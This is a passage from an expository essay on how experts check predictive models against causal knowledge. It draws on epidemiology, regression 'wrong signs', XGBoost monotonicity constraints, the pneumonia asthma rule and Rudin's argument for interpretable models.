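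Hill was also willing to infer a cause without a known mechanism, and he said that none of his nine viewpoints was indispensable. Among about a thousand workers and pensioners in the nickel refining industry of South Wales, 16 died of lung cancer between 1929 and 1938. National death rates would have predicted one. Another 11 died of cancer of the nasal sinuses, when fewer than one such death was expected. Nobody had identified the substance responsible, but Hill doubted that anyone would hesitate to call this a grave industrial hazard.

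Hill wanted to know whether an exposure causes a disease, while the person checking a model wants to know whether the model is sound. Savitz (2021), in *Epidemiology and biological plausibility in assessing causality*, objects to confusing two similar questions about epidemiological studies. He argues that a study gets no "validity bonus" for producing a result that biologists would have expected. Biology is separate evidence about whether the exposure causes the disease, and the study's validity depends only on its methods.

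Savitz worked on studies that suggested a link between power lines and cancer. Physicists and engineers often told epidemiologists that the findings must be wrong because they contradicted well-established results in other fields. Savitz replies that any error had to come from the studies themselves, for instance from how the researchers selected people or measured their exposure.

He is right about where the fault must lie, but outside knowledge can still be a good reason to suspect one. If a bathroom scale shows that a cat weighs 300 kilograms, the fault is in the scale, but the owner suspects it because she knows cats weigh far less. An expert can use her knowledge of causes to check a model in the same way. That knowledge can't repair a bad data set or improve a good one, though it may help her guess which kind she has.

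### Mechanism and correlation

The philosophers Federica Russo and Jon Williamson asked for more than Hill did. In *Interpreting Causality in the Health Sciences* (2007), they argued that establishing a causal claim in medicine requires evidence of both a correlation between the cause and the effect and a mechanism that links them. A correlation alone isn't enough because it can come from confounding, as with cigarette lighters and lung cancer. A mechanism isn't enough either, because a drug that helps one part of the body may harm another.

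Under this thesis, a domain expert who approves a predictive model's reasons would seem to supply the half of the evidence that the data lack. The model learns correlations from records, and the expert knows something about mechanisms.

Mattioli and Pelillo (2026), in *Scientific Explanations in Health Sciences*, apply the thesis and several rival accounts of medical explanation to AI. They conclude that people evaluating an explanation meant to guide treatment should ask whether it reflects what an intervention would change. Like Jacovi and Goldberg, they warn against explanations that are plausible but unfaithful.

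Howick (2011) argues in *Exposing the Vanities—and a Qualified Defense—of Mechanistic Reasoning* that medicine does not need both kinds of evidence. People took aspirin for a century before anyone found out how it relieves pain. The mechanisms of general anaesthesia and of deep brain stimulation, which doctors use to suppress tremors in advanced Parkinson's disease, are still not well understood. In each case, comparing patients who had the treatment with patients who didn't was enough to show that it worked.

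Howick also gives cases in which doctors relied on a convincing mechanism and were wrong. Doctors expected hormone replacement therapy (HRT) to protect women from heart disease, because they thought oestrogen lowered blood fats, widened blood vessels and made clots less likely. Correlations supported this view. One study compared the records of 2,656 women who took HRT with those of 3,437 who didn't, and found lower mortality from most causes among those who took it. Then in 2002 a large randomised trial pointed to harm, at least for women over 60.

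In the earlier data, women who didn't take HRT were also more likely to die by homicide. HRT can't prevent homicide, so the two groups evidently led different lives. A cardiologist in 1995 would probably still have approved of a model that gave HRT users a lower risk of heart disease. She would have had both a correlation and a mechanism, as Russo and Williamson require, but she would have been wrong to prescribe HRT on that basis.

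The philosopher Alex John London argues that accuracy should come before explanation in medical AI, because medicine has long succeeded without causal models. Mattioli and Pelillo contrast his view with that of several critics who think accuracy alone can't justify trust.

Defenders of the Russo-Williamson thesis have a few possible replies. Williamson told Howick that a trial can itself be evidence that some mechanism exists, even if nobody knows what it is. Howick answered that the trial is then supplying all the evidence. The philosopher Donald Gillies has proposed requiring only a plausible mechanism, a standard the early research on smoking would meet.

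Howick does think one weaker claim may be acceptable: trials and mechanistic reasoning tend to go wrong in different ways, so a result that both support is less likely to be spurious. That claim is enough to justify the expert's check, which doesn't have to be necessary or conclusive as long as it catches some mistakes that other tests miss.

### Wrong signs in economics

Economists make a similar comparison whenever they look at a table of regression results. A regression fits an equation to data, such as

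Q = a + bP + cY

where Q is the quantity of tea people buy, P is its price and Y is their income. Theory says that people buy less when the price goes up, so b should be negative. If it comes out positive, economists say it has the "wrong sign" and usually refuse to believe the equation.

*Oh No! I Got the Wrong Sign! What Should I Do?* (Kennedy, 2005) collects 40 examples of misleading results, most of them wrong signs, and treats the sign as a test of whether the economist has set up the equation properly. In one study of demand for Ceylonese tea, the price had a positive sign, which implied that people bought more tea when its price rose. The researchers had included the price of Brazilian coffee as the alternative but left out the price of other teas, such as Indian, which tea drinkers were more likely to switch to.

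In another of Kennedy's examples, smokers were more likely than non-smokers to be alive 20 years later. This could happen if the non-smokers in the sample were mostly older women. Adding age to the equation solved the problem. An economist or a doctor who knew nothing about statistics could have caught the error just by knowing that smoking kills people.

A coefficient can have the "wrong" sign even when the equation is sound. A regression of house prices on floor area, number of bathrooms and other features may give a family room a negative coefficient. The regression holds floor area constant, so a family room has to take space from the bedrooms or the dining room, and buyers may not like that. An economist who treats the negative sign as an error has misread the coefficient. Experts can easily make the same mistake with AI models, which may combine dozens of overlapping features.

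Sometimes the theory needs to change. Card and Krueger found in 1994 that a rise in the minimum wage had increased employment, although standard theory predicted a fall. Kennedy advises researchers to try to publish a wrong sign if they can find no reasonable explanation for it.

The opposite case should worry a model checker more. In 1997 Steven Levitt reported that more police meant less crime, as most people would expect. Five years later Justin McCrary pointed out that Levitt had multiplied at a step where he should have divided. With the correct calculation, police had no significant effect on crime. Checking the sign of the effect could not have found this error, because the faulty calculation gave the expected sign.

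Economists can also undermine the check by adding or removing variables until the sign looks right, since almost any data set will eventually produce the sign the theory predicts. Kennedy accepts that researchers should re-examine their data after a surprising result, but warns against mechanically changing an equation until it fits. *Estimated Parameters Do Not Get the "Wrong Sign" Due To Collinearity* shows that dropping a variable because it is correlated with others in the equation isn't a valid way to fix a wrong sign. It also shows that omitted variables can cause wrong signs, so dropping another could make the problem worse.

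Omitted variables can also make a correct sign fragile. In *The Effect of Omitted Variables on the Sign of Regression Coefficients*, Masten and Poirier show that, on one widely reported measure of robustness, it can take much less influence from omitted variables to reverse a coefficient's sign than to bring the coefficient to zero. A coefficient that looks robust by that measure may therefore have the right sign by luck.

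### How much a pass is worth

These disputes are easier to settle with some arithmetic. Suppose an expert checks 200 models, 100 sound and 100 flawed, and that sound models pass 90% of the time and flawed ones 30% of the time. These numbers are invented.

Of the 120 models that pass, 90 are sound, so a pass raises the probability of soundness from 50% to 75%. Of the 80 that fail, only 10 are sound, so a failure lowers it to 12.5%.

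In general, the odds after a pass are

P(sound | pass) / P(flawed | pass) = [P(pass | sound) / P(pass | flawed)] × [P(sound) / P(flawed)]

The first term on the right is the likelihood ratio, which measures how strongly the pass counts in the model's favour. Here it is 0.9/0.3, or 3. The last term is the odds before the check. If only one model in ten had been sound, a pass would have raised the odds from 1:9 to 3:9, which is still only a 25% chance that the model is sound.

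Now suppose that flawed models also pass 90% of the time. Then 180 models pass and 90 of them are sound, so the probability is still 50%. Even if the expert was careful and every reason she approved was medically correct, she has learned nothing about which models to trust.

A check therefore counts as evidence only if a bad model would probably have failed it. Suppose a heart disease model's most important features are age, smoking and blood pressure. These predict heart disease so well that almost any model trained on heart patients will use them, including one that also relies on which clinic took the blood pressure reading. A cardiologist would learn more by checking whether the model relies on the clinic.

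Each of the five premises affects these pass rates. If an explanation shows sensible reasons regardless of what the model is doing, flawed models will pass as often as sound ones. An expert who is tired or easily persuaded also lets more flawed models through. If she is mistaken about the causes, she will reject some sound models, just as the essayist ridiculed the idea that vermin spread typhus. If she is mistaken enough, flawed models will pass more often than sound ones, and her approval will be a reason to distrust a model. If models with sensible reasons do no better in use than other models, the check can't help predict which will work, even if it sorts them perfectly by their reasons.

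Repeated attempts also weaken the check. Suppose a developer can submit a new version after every failure, and each version has the same chance of passing as before. With three attempts, a flawed project has a 66% chance of passing at least once (1 − 0.7³), and a sound one is almost certain to. A pass then raises the probability that the project is sound to only about 60%. With ten attempts, that probability is 51%. An expert who sees only the final version should ask how many versions came before it.

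In practice nobody knows the 30%. Kennedy notes the same problem with wrong signs, where the test's chance of catching a bad equation (its power) is hard to work out because an equation can be bad in so many ways. The same expert might catch nearly every model that uses hospital stamps and miss nearly every one whose developers mixed up their training and test data.

### When developers build in the agreement

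Suppose a bank builds its risk model so that predicted risk can never fall as a borrower's debt rises. An analyst then checks the finished model and finds that more debt means more risk. She has learned nothing from this, because the model was built to give that result. It would have passed the same check even if its training records had been badly corrupted.

The bank has used a monotonicity constraint. In symbols, an increasing constraint on a feature x requires that

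f(x₁, …, x, …, xₙ) ≤ f(x₁, …, x′, …, xₙ) whenever x ≤ x′

where f is the model's prediction and everything except x stays the same. In XGBoost, a popular program for building predictive models, the user enters +1 for a feature that may only raise the prediction, −1 for one that may only lower it and 0 for no constraint, as XGBoost's *Monotonic Constraints* explains.

Programs like XGBoost add up the outputs of many small decision trees. A tree might add one number to a borrower's risk score if their debt is more than 40% of their income, and another if it isn't. The program tests many possible dividing lines and keeps the one that most reduces the error. It builds each new tree to correct the errors that the earlier ones left.

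With an increasing constraint on debt, XGBoost rejects any split that would give the high-debt side a lower score than the low-debt side. Later splits could undo this, so XGBoost also bounds the scores within each branch. For example, if a split gives 2 points to borrowers with low debt and 6 to those with high debt, XGBoost might set a limit of 4. No later split could then take the low-debt side above 4 or the high-debt side below it. Since no tree's score falls as debt rises, the total can't fall either.

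A constraint can make a model agree with an expert even where the expert is wrong. XGBoost's guide gives an example with simulated data, in which the outcome rises overall with one feature but goes up and down in waves. Without a constraint, the model reproduces the waves. With the constraint, it keeps the upward trend but loses the waves, although they are part of the true relationship.

On actual loans, constraining a model this way seems to do little harm to its predictions. Koklev (2025), in *What's the Price of Monotonicity?*, trained models with and without constraints on five public data sets about borrowers and companies. He constrained a feature only where economic reasoning and earlier research gave a clear direction. The constraints reduced the AUC by between roughly zero and 2.9%, so at worst an AUC of 0.80 would have become about 0.78. The loss was usually under 0.2% on the large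 data sets and greatest on smaller ones where he had constrained many features.

There are good reasons to accept a small loss. American lenders have to tell refused applicants the main reasons for the refusal. In *Monotone models*, a public GitHub discussion started by Garve, one contributor pointed out that if a model's risk curve for debt is U-shaped, a lender could end up telling an applicant that their debt was both too high and too low. Chen and Ye, in *How to Address Monotonicity for Model Risk Management?* (2023), found that models often violate monotonicity in practice if nobody enforces it.

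The bank can therefore also learn something by checking an unconstrained model. If such models often get the direction wrong, one that gets it right has passed a test it could have failed.

An analyst may not be able to tell from a model's attributions whether it was built with constraints. *Constrained machine learning models for credit default prediction* compared XGBoost models with and without constraints on data from Lending Club, an American online lender. The constraints pulled people's predicted risks towards the average, but made relatively little difference to how an attribution method divided each prediction among the features. The analyst should ask the developers which constraints they imposed.

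Constraints can even hide the problem they were supposed to fix. In the GitHub discussion, the machine-learning researcher Rich Caruana describes a hypothetical data set that contains the same feature twice, with a constraint on only one copy. The model will satisfy the constraint on that copy and use the other to cancel the constraint's effect.

Real data often contain near copies of a variable, though rarely exact ones. Suppose a bank records both total debt and monthly repayments, and constrains only the effect of total debt in its model. Between one borrower and another with more debt and higher repayments, the debt chart might show risk rising by 2 points, as the analyst expects, while the repayments chart shows it falling by 5. The second borrower then gets a risk score 3 points lower. If the analyst looks only at the debt chart, the constraint has made the model look better to her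 without changing that borrower's score.

For this reason, the documentation for another modelling program, InterpretML's *ExplainableBoostingRegressor*, generally recommends training the model first and imposing the constraint afterwards. The program's tool for this replaces a feature's curve with the closest one that never moves in the wrong direction. For example, suppose scores must not fall as debt rises, and three equally large groups of borrowers, in order of increasing debt, have scores of 10, 14 and 12. The tool replaces the last two scores with their average, giving 10, 13 and 13.

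Several users in the GitHub discussion would still rather set constraints during training, especially if they need one on every feature. But training without constraints first lets an analyst see that the risk fell from 14 to 12 before anyone smooths out the drop. She can then find out whether it came from too few borrowers, an error in the records or a real pattern among people with large debts, such as banks lending the most to those they already trust.

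## The pneumonia model and the difference between an association and a cause

The argument for checking a model's reasons assumes that an expert can compare what the model relies on with the causes of the outcome. This was harder than comparing two lists in the best-known example, a set of models that predicted who would die of pneumonia. In one of them, a factor seemed to affect the prediction in the wrong direction. The researchers were right to worry about it, even though the model accurately reflected its data.

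### The asthma rule

In the mid-1990s, researchers in Pittsburgh and elsewhere wanted to know which pneumonia patients could safely stay at home with antibiotics. Hospital care cost many times more, and some patients didn't need it. The idea was for a model to estimate each patient's probability of dying, so that doctors could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home.

*An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) describes the main data set, which held the records of 14,199 adults treated for pneumonia at 78 American hospitals in 1987 and 1988. About 11% of them died. The models could use 46 features of each patient, from age to blood tests and X-ray findings. Clinical experts had picked these features because each had a known or suspected association with death from pneumonia. Asthma was one of them, so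 an expert who saw only the list of inputs would not have objected.

One of the methods produced rules that anyone could read, such as "if systolic blood pressure is below 60, the risk is high". In *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models*, Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues (1995) specified how much worse it was to classify a patient who died as low-risk than to classify a survivor as high-risk. When they weighted the first mistake 30 times as heavily as the second, the rules put 1,521 of the 4,352 test patients in the low-risk group, and 15 of those died. That is about 1%, the level the project's doctors had asked for.

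The program learned a rule that a history of asthma lowers a patient's chance of dying from pneumonia. Caruana, who worked on the project, remarks in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* (2017) that you don't need a background in medicine to question this. The team took the rule to the doctors at the next project meeting. The doctors considered asthma a serious risk factor, but after some thought they said the pattern was probably real. Pneumonia patients with asthma would probably have been admitted at once, perhaps straight to intensive care. People with asthma also watch their breathing and may seek help sooner. If so, fast and aggressive treatment had lowered their death rate below that of other patients.

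### Right about the records, wrong for the decision

As an invented example, suppose the records cover 1,000 pneumonia patients with asthma and 10,000 without. Every patient with asthma goes to intensive care, and 5% of them die, but 20% would die without that care. Among the patients without asthma, 11% die.

The records then contain 50 deaths among the patients with asthma and 1,100 among the rest, so a good model will predict risks of 5% and 11%. Both figures are correct, and they will also be accurate for new records from the same hospitals, because those hospitals keep sending patients with asthma to intensive care.

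Now a hospital uses the model to send home everyone with a predicted risk below 6%. Only the treatment of the 1,000 patients with asthma changes. They all go home, and 200 of them die instead of 50, so acting on an accurate prediction leads to 150 more deaths.

In Pearl's notation, P(death | asthma) is 5%, while P(death | asthma, do(home)), the death rate if patients with asthma were sent home, is 20%. A doctor deciding whether to send a patient home needs the second number, but the model estimates the first. An insurer predicting how many of its customers will survive pneumonia needs the first, at least while hospitals keep treating them the same way. Caruana uses the same contrast to argue that whether a model is correct depends on what people use it for.

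In the example, the researchers couldn't have got the 20% from the records, however many they had, because every patient with asthma received intensive care. If a few hadn't, they would probably have been the mildest cases, and their death rate would have been misleadingly low. An experiment that sent patients home at random would give the true rate, but Cooper and colleagues ruled it out as unethical. They assumed instead that a patient with a very low probability of death in hospital would also have a very low probability at home.

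Ambrosino and colleagues had listed the same assumption among the limitations of their study. So the team knew in general terms that hospital records might mislead them about patients at home. The asthma rule gave them a specific group of patients for whom the assumption looked false.

### Why the team rejected the neural network

The project's most accurate models were neural networks, whose calculations nobody could read. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) explains why the team decided against using them on patients. A simple rule learner had found the asthma pattern, so the team reasoned that the networks had surely found it too. The team could correct for that pattern, for example by leaving patients with asthma out of the training data, but it had no way to find out what else needed correcting. Pregnant women with pneumonia, for instance, might also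 have received unusually aggressive treatment, in which case a network would recommend sending them home as well.

The team chose logistic regression, which multiplies each feature by a weight and adds the results. This model had also given asthma a weight that lowered the predicted risk, but the researchers could see the weight and change it.

This choice seems to have made the predictions much less accurate. On one data set, the neural network had an AUC of 0.86 and logistic regression only 0.77. These figures match those in Cooper, Abraham and colleagues (2005), *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia*, a study of a separate group of 2,287 patients. Its models predicted a "dire outcome", which meant death within 30 days, a severe complication or admission to intensive care for reasons such as respiratory failure.

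The team probably gave up less accuracy for safety than the scores of 0.86 for the network and 0.77 for logistic regression suggest. Logistic regression had scored 0.83 with 1,200 training patients and fell to 0.77 when the researchers added 400 more, possibly because of the way it selected its variables. More readable methods did much better, including a rule learner that scored 0.85, which was not significantly worse than the network. On the data set of 14,199 patients, the network beat logistic regression by only about 0.02.

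The smaller data set did include patients whom doctors had treated at home, but that only partly solved the problem. At one setting, the network recommended home treatment for 394 of the 686 test patients, and only five of the 394 had a dire outcome. But 132 of them had been treated in hospital, and Cooper and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how they would have done at home.

### The additive model

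Twenty years later, Caruana and his new colleagues went back to the 14,199 patients with a type of model that is both accurate and readable. It has the form

g(E[y]) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

where y is 1 if the patient died and 0 if not, so that E[y] is the probability of death, p. The function g converts this probability into log odds, log(p / (1 − p)). The constant β₀ sets the average level. Each fⱼ is a curve that shows how many points a single feature adds or subtracts, and each fᵢⱼ does the same for a pair of features, such as age and cancer. The program fits the single curves first and then adds the pairs that best explain the remaining errors. For pneumonia it kept ten of the 1,035 possible pairs.

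A doctor can work through a prediction by hand. If all the curves are at zero, the log odds are about −2.1, which is a risk of 10.9%. The age curve adds about 0.35 for a patient of 86, which raises the risk to 14.8%. It subtracts 0.27 for a patient under 50, which lowers the risk to 8.5%.

This model had an AUC of 0.857, against 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 for a random forest, which combines many decision trees. Part of the gain came from letting the program shape the curves. Medical experts in the 1990s had divided continuous features into ranges, such as ages 64 to 68 and 69 to 72. When Caruana and colleagues gave the additive model these ranges instead of the original values, its AUC fell by about 0.01.

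The graph for asthma showed the old pattern, in which patients with asthma had a lower risk. An expert can repair this by deleting the graph or redrawing it so asthma raises the risk. Each graph averages zero over the training patients, so deleting one doesn't shift the predictions up or down overall.

The right new value is less obvious. In *Interpretability, Then What?* (2022), a physician used an interactive tool to edit this same model and gave patients with asthma an average risk. The paper calls this edit conservative because their risk should arguably be above average. Such an edit makes the model less dangerous, but its predictions for these patients may still be far from their true risk. In the invented example above, the model would subtract 0.85 points for asthma. Setting that to zero would raise the predicted risk from 5% to 11%, but the risk at home is 20%. To reach 20%, the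 expert would have to add 0.70 points instead, a number she can't get from the records.

In *Interactive Machine Learning via Transparent Modeling* (2017), Caruana advises against deleting asthma from the data before training. Without an asthma feature, the model can learn part of the same pattern from wheezing, which many patients with asthma have. If asthma stays in the data, its own graph can capture most of the pattern, and an expert can then edit that graph.

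The additive model also gave a lower risk to patients with chronic lung disease and to those with a history of chest pain. Caruana and colleagues suspected that the cause was the same as with asthma, and that these patients may also get earlier and more aggressive care. They wanted further investigation before anyone removed or changed the two graphs. The rule learner of the 1990s had produced no rules about chest pain, so the team had no warning of that pattern. Caruana believes that the rejected neural network had learned it too.

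### Was intensive care really the reason?

The doctors' explanation of the asthma rule was an educated guess. The team couldn't test it using the 46 features, because none of them recorded who went to intensive care. Later studies give some reasons to doubt the explanation.

Cleveland Clinic's *Asthma associated with decreased sepsis related mortality* describes a study of patients admitted to American hospitals with pneumonia, urinary infections or skin infections. The researchers suspected that asthma, which keeps parts of the immune system on alert, might help the body fight infection. According to Healio's *Asthma protects against sepsis, sepsis-related mortality* (2017), patients with asthma had 59% lower odds of dying in hospital, after adjustment for factors including age, income and other illnesses. Their odds of going to intensive care were also 20% lower. If intensive care explained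 their better survival, they should have gone there more often than other patients.

*Association between comorbid asthma and prognosis of critically ill patients* compares patients with severe sepsis who were all in intensive care. Within 28 days, 21.6% of the 125 patients with stable asthma had died, compared with 34.4% of the 2,327 without asthma. These are raw rates, and the groups may have differed in other ways, but access to intensive care can't explain the gap.

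*Severity and outcomes of community acquired pneumonia* reports some of those other differences among 4,079 pneumonia patients, 139 of whom had asthma. The patients with asthma were on average nine years younger and had less severe pneumonia when they arrived. A smaller share of them smoked, and 53% used inhaled steroids, compared with 17% of the others. The additive model accounted for age and many signs of severity but had no information about smoking or steroids.

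None of this settles what happened in American hospitals in 1987, when doctors may have used intensive care differently. But the explanation matters, because sending patients with asthma home would be dangerous if they survived because of prompt hospital treatment. If they survived because fewer of them smoked, they would keep that advantage at home. Doctors may also have admitted people with asthma as a precaution, even with mild pneumonia, and sent similar patients without asthma home. The hospital records would then contain many mild cases among patients with asthma and few among the rest.

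The team was sensible not to act on the rule, and didn't need to know which explanation was right, because it had no evidence about how patients with asthma would do at home and a mistake could have killed people. But the explanation about intensive care is plausible only in the weak sense that someone could think of a mechanism. If the doctors had been asked to approve a rule that asthma raises the risk, they would probably have approved it just as readily, with no better evidence from these records.

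### Diagnosis works backwards from effects

With asthma, the mismatch between the model and medical knowledge was a useful warning. But an expert should expect a mismatch in a diagnostic model, which has to rely on effects of the disease such as fever. A doctor can't use the known causes of pneumonia, such as smoking and old age, to work out which of two elderly smokers has it today.

The first computer programs for diagnosis, which date from the early 1960s, made the direction explicit. They updated the odds of a disease in the same way as an expert's pass updates the odds that a model is sound, but with a separate likelihood ratio for each finding:

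P(f | D) / P(f | not D)

where D is the disease and f the finding. Multiplying the ratios together assumes that, among people who have the disease, those with one symptom are no more likely than the rest to have another, and likewise among people who don't have it. Both probabilities run from the disease to its effects. They are the sort of thing a medical textbook might contain, such as how many pneumonia patients have a fever. The calculation turns them round.

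Suppose 5% of the people who come to a clinic with a cough have pneumonia. Fever occurs in 80% of those with pneumonia and 20% of the others, and crackling in the lungs occurs in 60% and 10%, respectively. For a patient with both, the odds of pneumonia start at 5:95. The fever multiplies them by 4 and the crackling by 6, which gives 120:95, or a probability of 56%.

An expert can still check such a model against what she knows about causes by asking whether pneumonia would produce a finding and whether anything else could produce or hide it. Suppose the patient took paracetamol an hour ago and no longer has a fever. The model now multiplies the odds by 0.25 for the missing fever, and the probability drops from 56% to 7%, although the drug hasn't treated the infection. A doctor who knows this will ask about paracetamol before she believes the 7%. She could approve the model's use of fever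 and still object that it has no feature for drugs that suppress fever.

One method that Cooper and colleagues used draws a network of arrows between the features and the outcome. Several different networks can fit the same data equally well, so the direction of the arrows may not matter for pure prediction. These networks are equivalent for predicting who will die, as Cooper and colleagues noted, but not for predicting what a treatment would do.

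### Proxies

A feature can also help predict an outcome without being its cause or effect, by standing in for something nobody measured. Caruana and colleagues built a second additive model to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days of going home. They trained it on 195,901 patients with 3,956 features each. The strongest predictors were counts of recent visits. The model gave one patient, who had been an inpatient 19 times in the past year, a 93% probability of returning within 30 days.

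Like the cigarette lighter, these counts are a proxy, in this case for serious illness. A nurse who has time to phone ten patients this week could reasonably use the model to choose them. But a manager who turned patients away to keep their visit counts down would not improve their health.

A proxy can affect the predicted risk in ways that make sense only to someone who knows the hospital. A few recent outpatient visits raised the predicted risk, but 100 to 200 in a year lowered it. Many patients with that many visits were coming in once or twice a week for dialysis, so they were already getting regular care. An expert who assumed that more visits always mean more risk would have marked this pattern as an error.

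The pneumonia data also recorded a heart rate of zero for 91% of patients, because the database entered a zero whenever the value was normal or missing. It contained no heart rates between 40 and 120. The model handled this well enough in testing because the test records used the same code. But if another hospital entered a healthy rate of 75, the model would have to estimate the patient's risk from a part of its heart-rate curve where it had seen no patients.

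The expert's medical knowledge helps her little here, because very slow and very fast heart rates both raised the predicted risk, as they should. To find the problem, she has to know how people filled in the database.

### One regression, several kinds of coefficient

Even where every feature is a real cause of the outcome, an expert can't simply read the size of each effect from the model. Epidemiologists know this mistake as the Table 2 fallacy, because the second table of a medical paper often lists the coefficients of a regression, one under another. Westreich and Greenland (2013), in *The Table 2 Fallacy*, gave it the name. Their example is a study of whether HIV infection raises the risk of stroke, with these causal relations:

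- age → smoking, HIV and stroke
- smoking → HIV and stroke
- HIV → stroke

Age and smoking are confounders for the effect of HIV, so the researchers include them:

log odds of stroke = β₀ + β₁ HIV + β₂ smoking + β₃ age

If the diagram is right, β₁ is the whole effect of HIV on the log odds of stroke for people of a given age and smoking level. But β₂ is only part of the effect of smoking. In the diagram, smoking also makes HIV infection more likely, and the regression leaves out this route because it holds HIV fixed. For the same reason, β₃ leaves out the effects of age through smoking and HIV.

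Suppose, on a simpler scale, that HIV adds 10 percentage points to the risk of stroke. Smoking adds 2 points directly and also raises the chance of HIV infection by 20 percentage points, which adds another 0.2 × 10 = 2 points. The total effect of smoking is 4 points, but its coefficient is 2. An expert who knows from other studies that the effect is 4 might wrongly conclude that the coefficient is too low.

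The problem gets worse if an unmeasured factor U, such as job stress, affects both smoking and stroke. The coefficient for smoking then includes some of the harm done by stress. The coefficient for HIV is still correct, because stress is linked to HIV only through smoking, which the regression holds fixed. Surprisingly, the coefficient for age becomes wrong too, even though stress is unrelated to age.

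To see why, suppose older people smoke more. A young smoker is then more likely than an old one to have a stressful job, since his age explains less of his smoking. When the regression compares smokers of different ages, it also compares people under different amounts of stress. The extra strokes among the stressed young smokers make age look less dangerous than it is.

Westreich and Greenland recommend a separate regression for each effect. The regression for HIV includes all three features, the one for smoking includes smoking and age, and the one for age includes age alone. Five years later, *Revisiting the Table 2 Fallacy* (Bandoli, Palmsten and colleagues, 2018) described such tables as still common and used an example about pre-eclampsia and premature birth to show how they can mislead. Predictive models are easy to misread in the same way, and on a larger scale, because their developers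 choose features to improve the predictions and usually don't draw a diagram.

The asthma graph is an example. One of the 46 features in the pneumonia data is the number of diseases a patient has from a list of ten that includes asthma, so changing a patient's asthma entry from "no" to "yes" also raises that number by one. In the additive model, having none of the ten diseases lowers the risk score. If the asthma graph subtracts 0.3 points and going from no diseases to one adds 0.2, an otherwise healthy patient's score is only 0.1 points lower with asthma. If going from none to one adds 0.4, her score is higher with asthma, as the doctors would expect, even though the asthma graph alone lowers it.

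These numbers are invented, but the overlap between the two features is real. The same overlap exists for chronic lung disease, which is also on the list. Before an expert objects to either graph, she should ask for the model's full predictions for two patients who differ only in that disease, with the count adjusted to match. Caruana and colleagues warn that if someone added or removed features and retrained the model, the graphs for the remaining features would change.

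### Should this association be there?

An expert can therefore compare a model's reasons with known causes, but she shouldn't expect them to be the same. She should instead ask whether this association should be in the model, given how the data arose and what the prediction will be used for.

Whether a model should include the asthma rule depends on how the model will be used. The data came from patients who had all received hospital treatment, so those with asthma may have died less often because they got the best treatment. An insurer can still use the association, but a doctor deciding whether to withhold that treatment can't. A diagnostic model should include fever unless many of the patients have taken medicine to lower it. A model should include the number of past hospital visits if the aim is to find people who need help, but not if the hospital plans to reduce visits as a way of making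 people healthier.

To answer the question, the expert has to know things that are not in a medical textbook. The doctors in Pittsburgh could suggest a reason for the asthma rule because they knew what happens when someone with asthma and pneumonia arrives at an emergency department. A lung biologist who had never worked in a hospital might have rejected the rule without being able to explain it.

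She may also need to read the documentation of the data. In the pneumonia records, for example, low blood pressure goes with a higher risk of death, as any doctor would expect. But Cooper and colleagues mention that the database recorded the most abnormal value from a patient's first 48 hours in hospital. Some patients recorded with very low blood pressure may therefore have arrived with a normal reading and got worse the next day. A doctor deciding on arrival whether to admit a patient has only the first reading, and the model's risk estimate for a normal reading may be too low.

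## Whether readable models and attributions show what a model relies on

The doctors in Pittsburgh could question the asthma rule because they could read it. An expert checking a neural network has no such rule to read and instead sees an explanation that may not be faithful to the model. Using only models that people can read solves this problem but leaves another. The alternative, keeping the complex model and computing attributions for it, works only some of the time.

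### The case for readable models

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin has made the best-known argument for readable models. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, suggests a rule that nobody may use an unreadable model for certain high-stakes decisions if a readable one performs as well. Her main example predicts whether someone will be arrested within two years. A program called CORELS produced the whole model from records in Broward County, Florida:

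1. If the person is a man aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest.
2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

On the Florida data, this list and COMPAS, the secret tool in the Loomis case, had similar rates of false alarms and missed arrests. COMPAS needs more than 130 pieces of information about each person, while the list needs three. If clerks get 1% of the entries wrong, about 73% of COMPAS forms will contain at least one mistake (1 − 0.99¹³⁰), compared with about 3% of forms for the list.

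A judge who thinks youth should count in a defendant's favour can also see that the list counts it against him. It predicts an arrest for a 19-year-old man with no criminal record, but not for a 30-year-old with three prior offences.

CORELS finds its list by minimising

(share of training cases that the list gets wrong) + λ × (number of rules)

where λ is the price of an extra rule. Suppose λ is 0.01. A list of three rules that gets 34% of cases wrong scores 0.37. Adding a fourth rule that cuts the errors to 33.5% raises the score to 0.375, so the program leaves it out. Finding the best list is a hard computational problem, because the number of possible lists is enormous, but CORELS solved it for the Florida data in under a minute.

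Rudin objects that post hoc explanations must be wrong somewhere. She mostly means simpler models that imitate the complex one. If the imitation were perfect, it could replace the original. If it matches the original 90% of the time, its user doesn't know which 10% of cases it gets wrong.

An imitation may match every prediction of the original model while using different features. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores. Race made a difference in this model even after allowing for age and criminal history, and ProPublica accused COMPAS of racial bias. But this result describes ProPublica's own model. Rudin replies that COMPAS seems to be non-linear and may not use race at all, except through its correlation with age and criminal history.

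Some explanations, though, come from testing the model itself rather than imitating it. If a bank deletes one missed payment from an applicant's record, runs its model again and gets an approval, then "without that missed payment, you would have got the loan" is true of the model. Rudin thinks such statements leave out too much for serious decisions, but that doesn't make them wrong.

Rudin calls it a myth that unreadable models are more accurate on tables of meaningful features, though people accept such models mainly because they expect them to be more accurate. When she worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed set of data. The team gained far more by reading its models and correcting the problems it noticed in the records.

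A broader comparison mostly supports her. *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?* (Chang, Tan and colleagues, 2020) compared nine kinds of additive model with two more complex methods on ten data sets. The additive models were the type that Caruana's team used for pneumonia, but without the pairs of features. The best of them had an average AUC of 0.866, while the complex methods averaged 0.866 and 0.855. But on one set of intensive care records the complex methods did better, with a top AUC of 0.860 against 0.835 for the best additive model, and a hospital might reasonably hesitate to use the additive model there.

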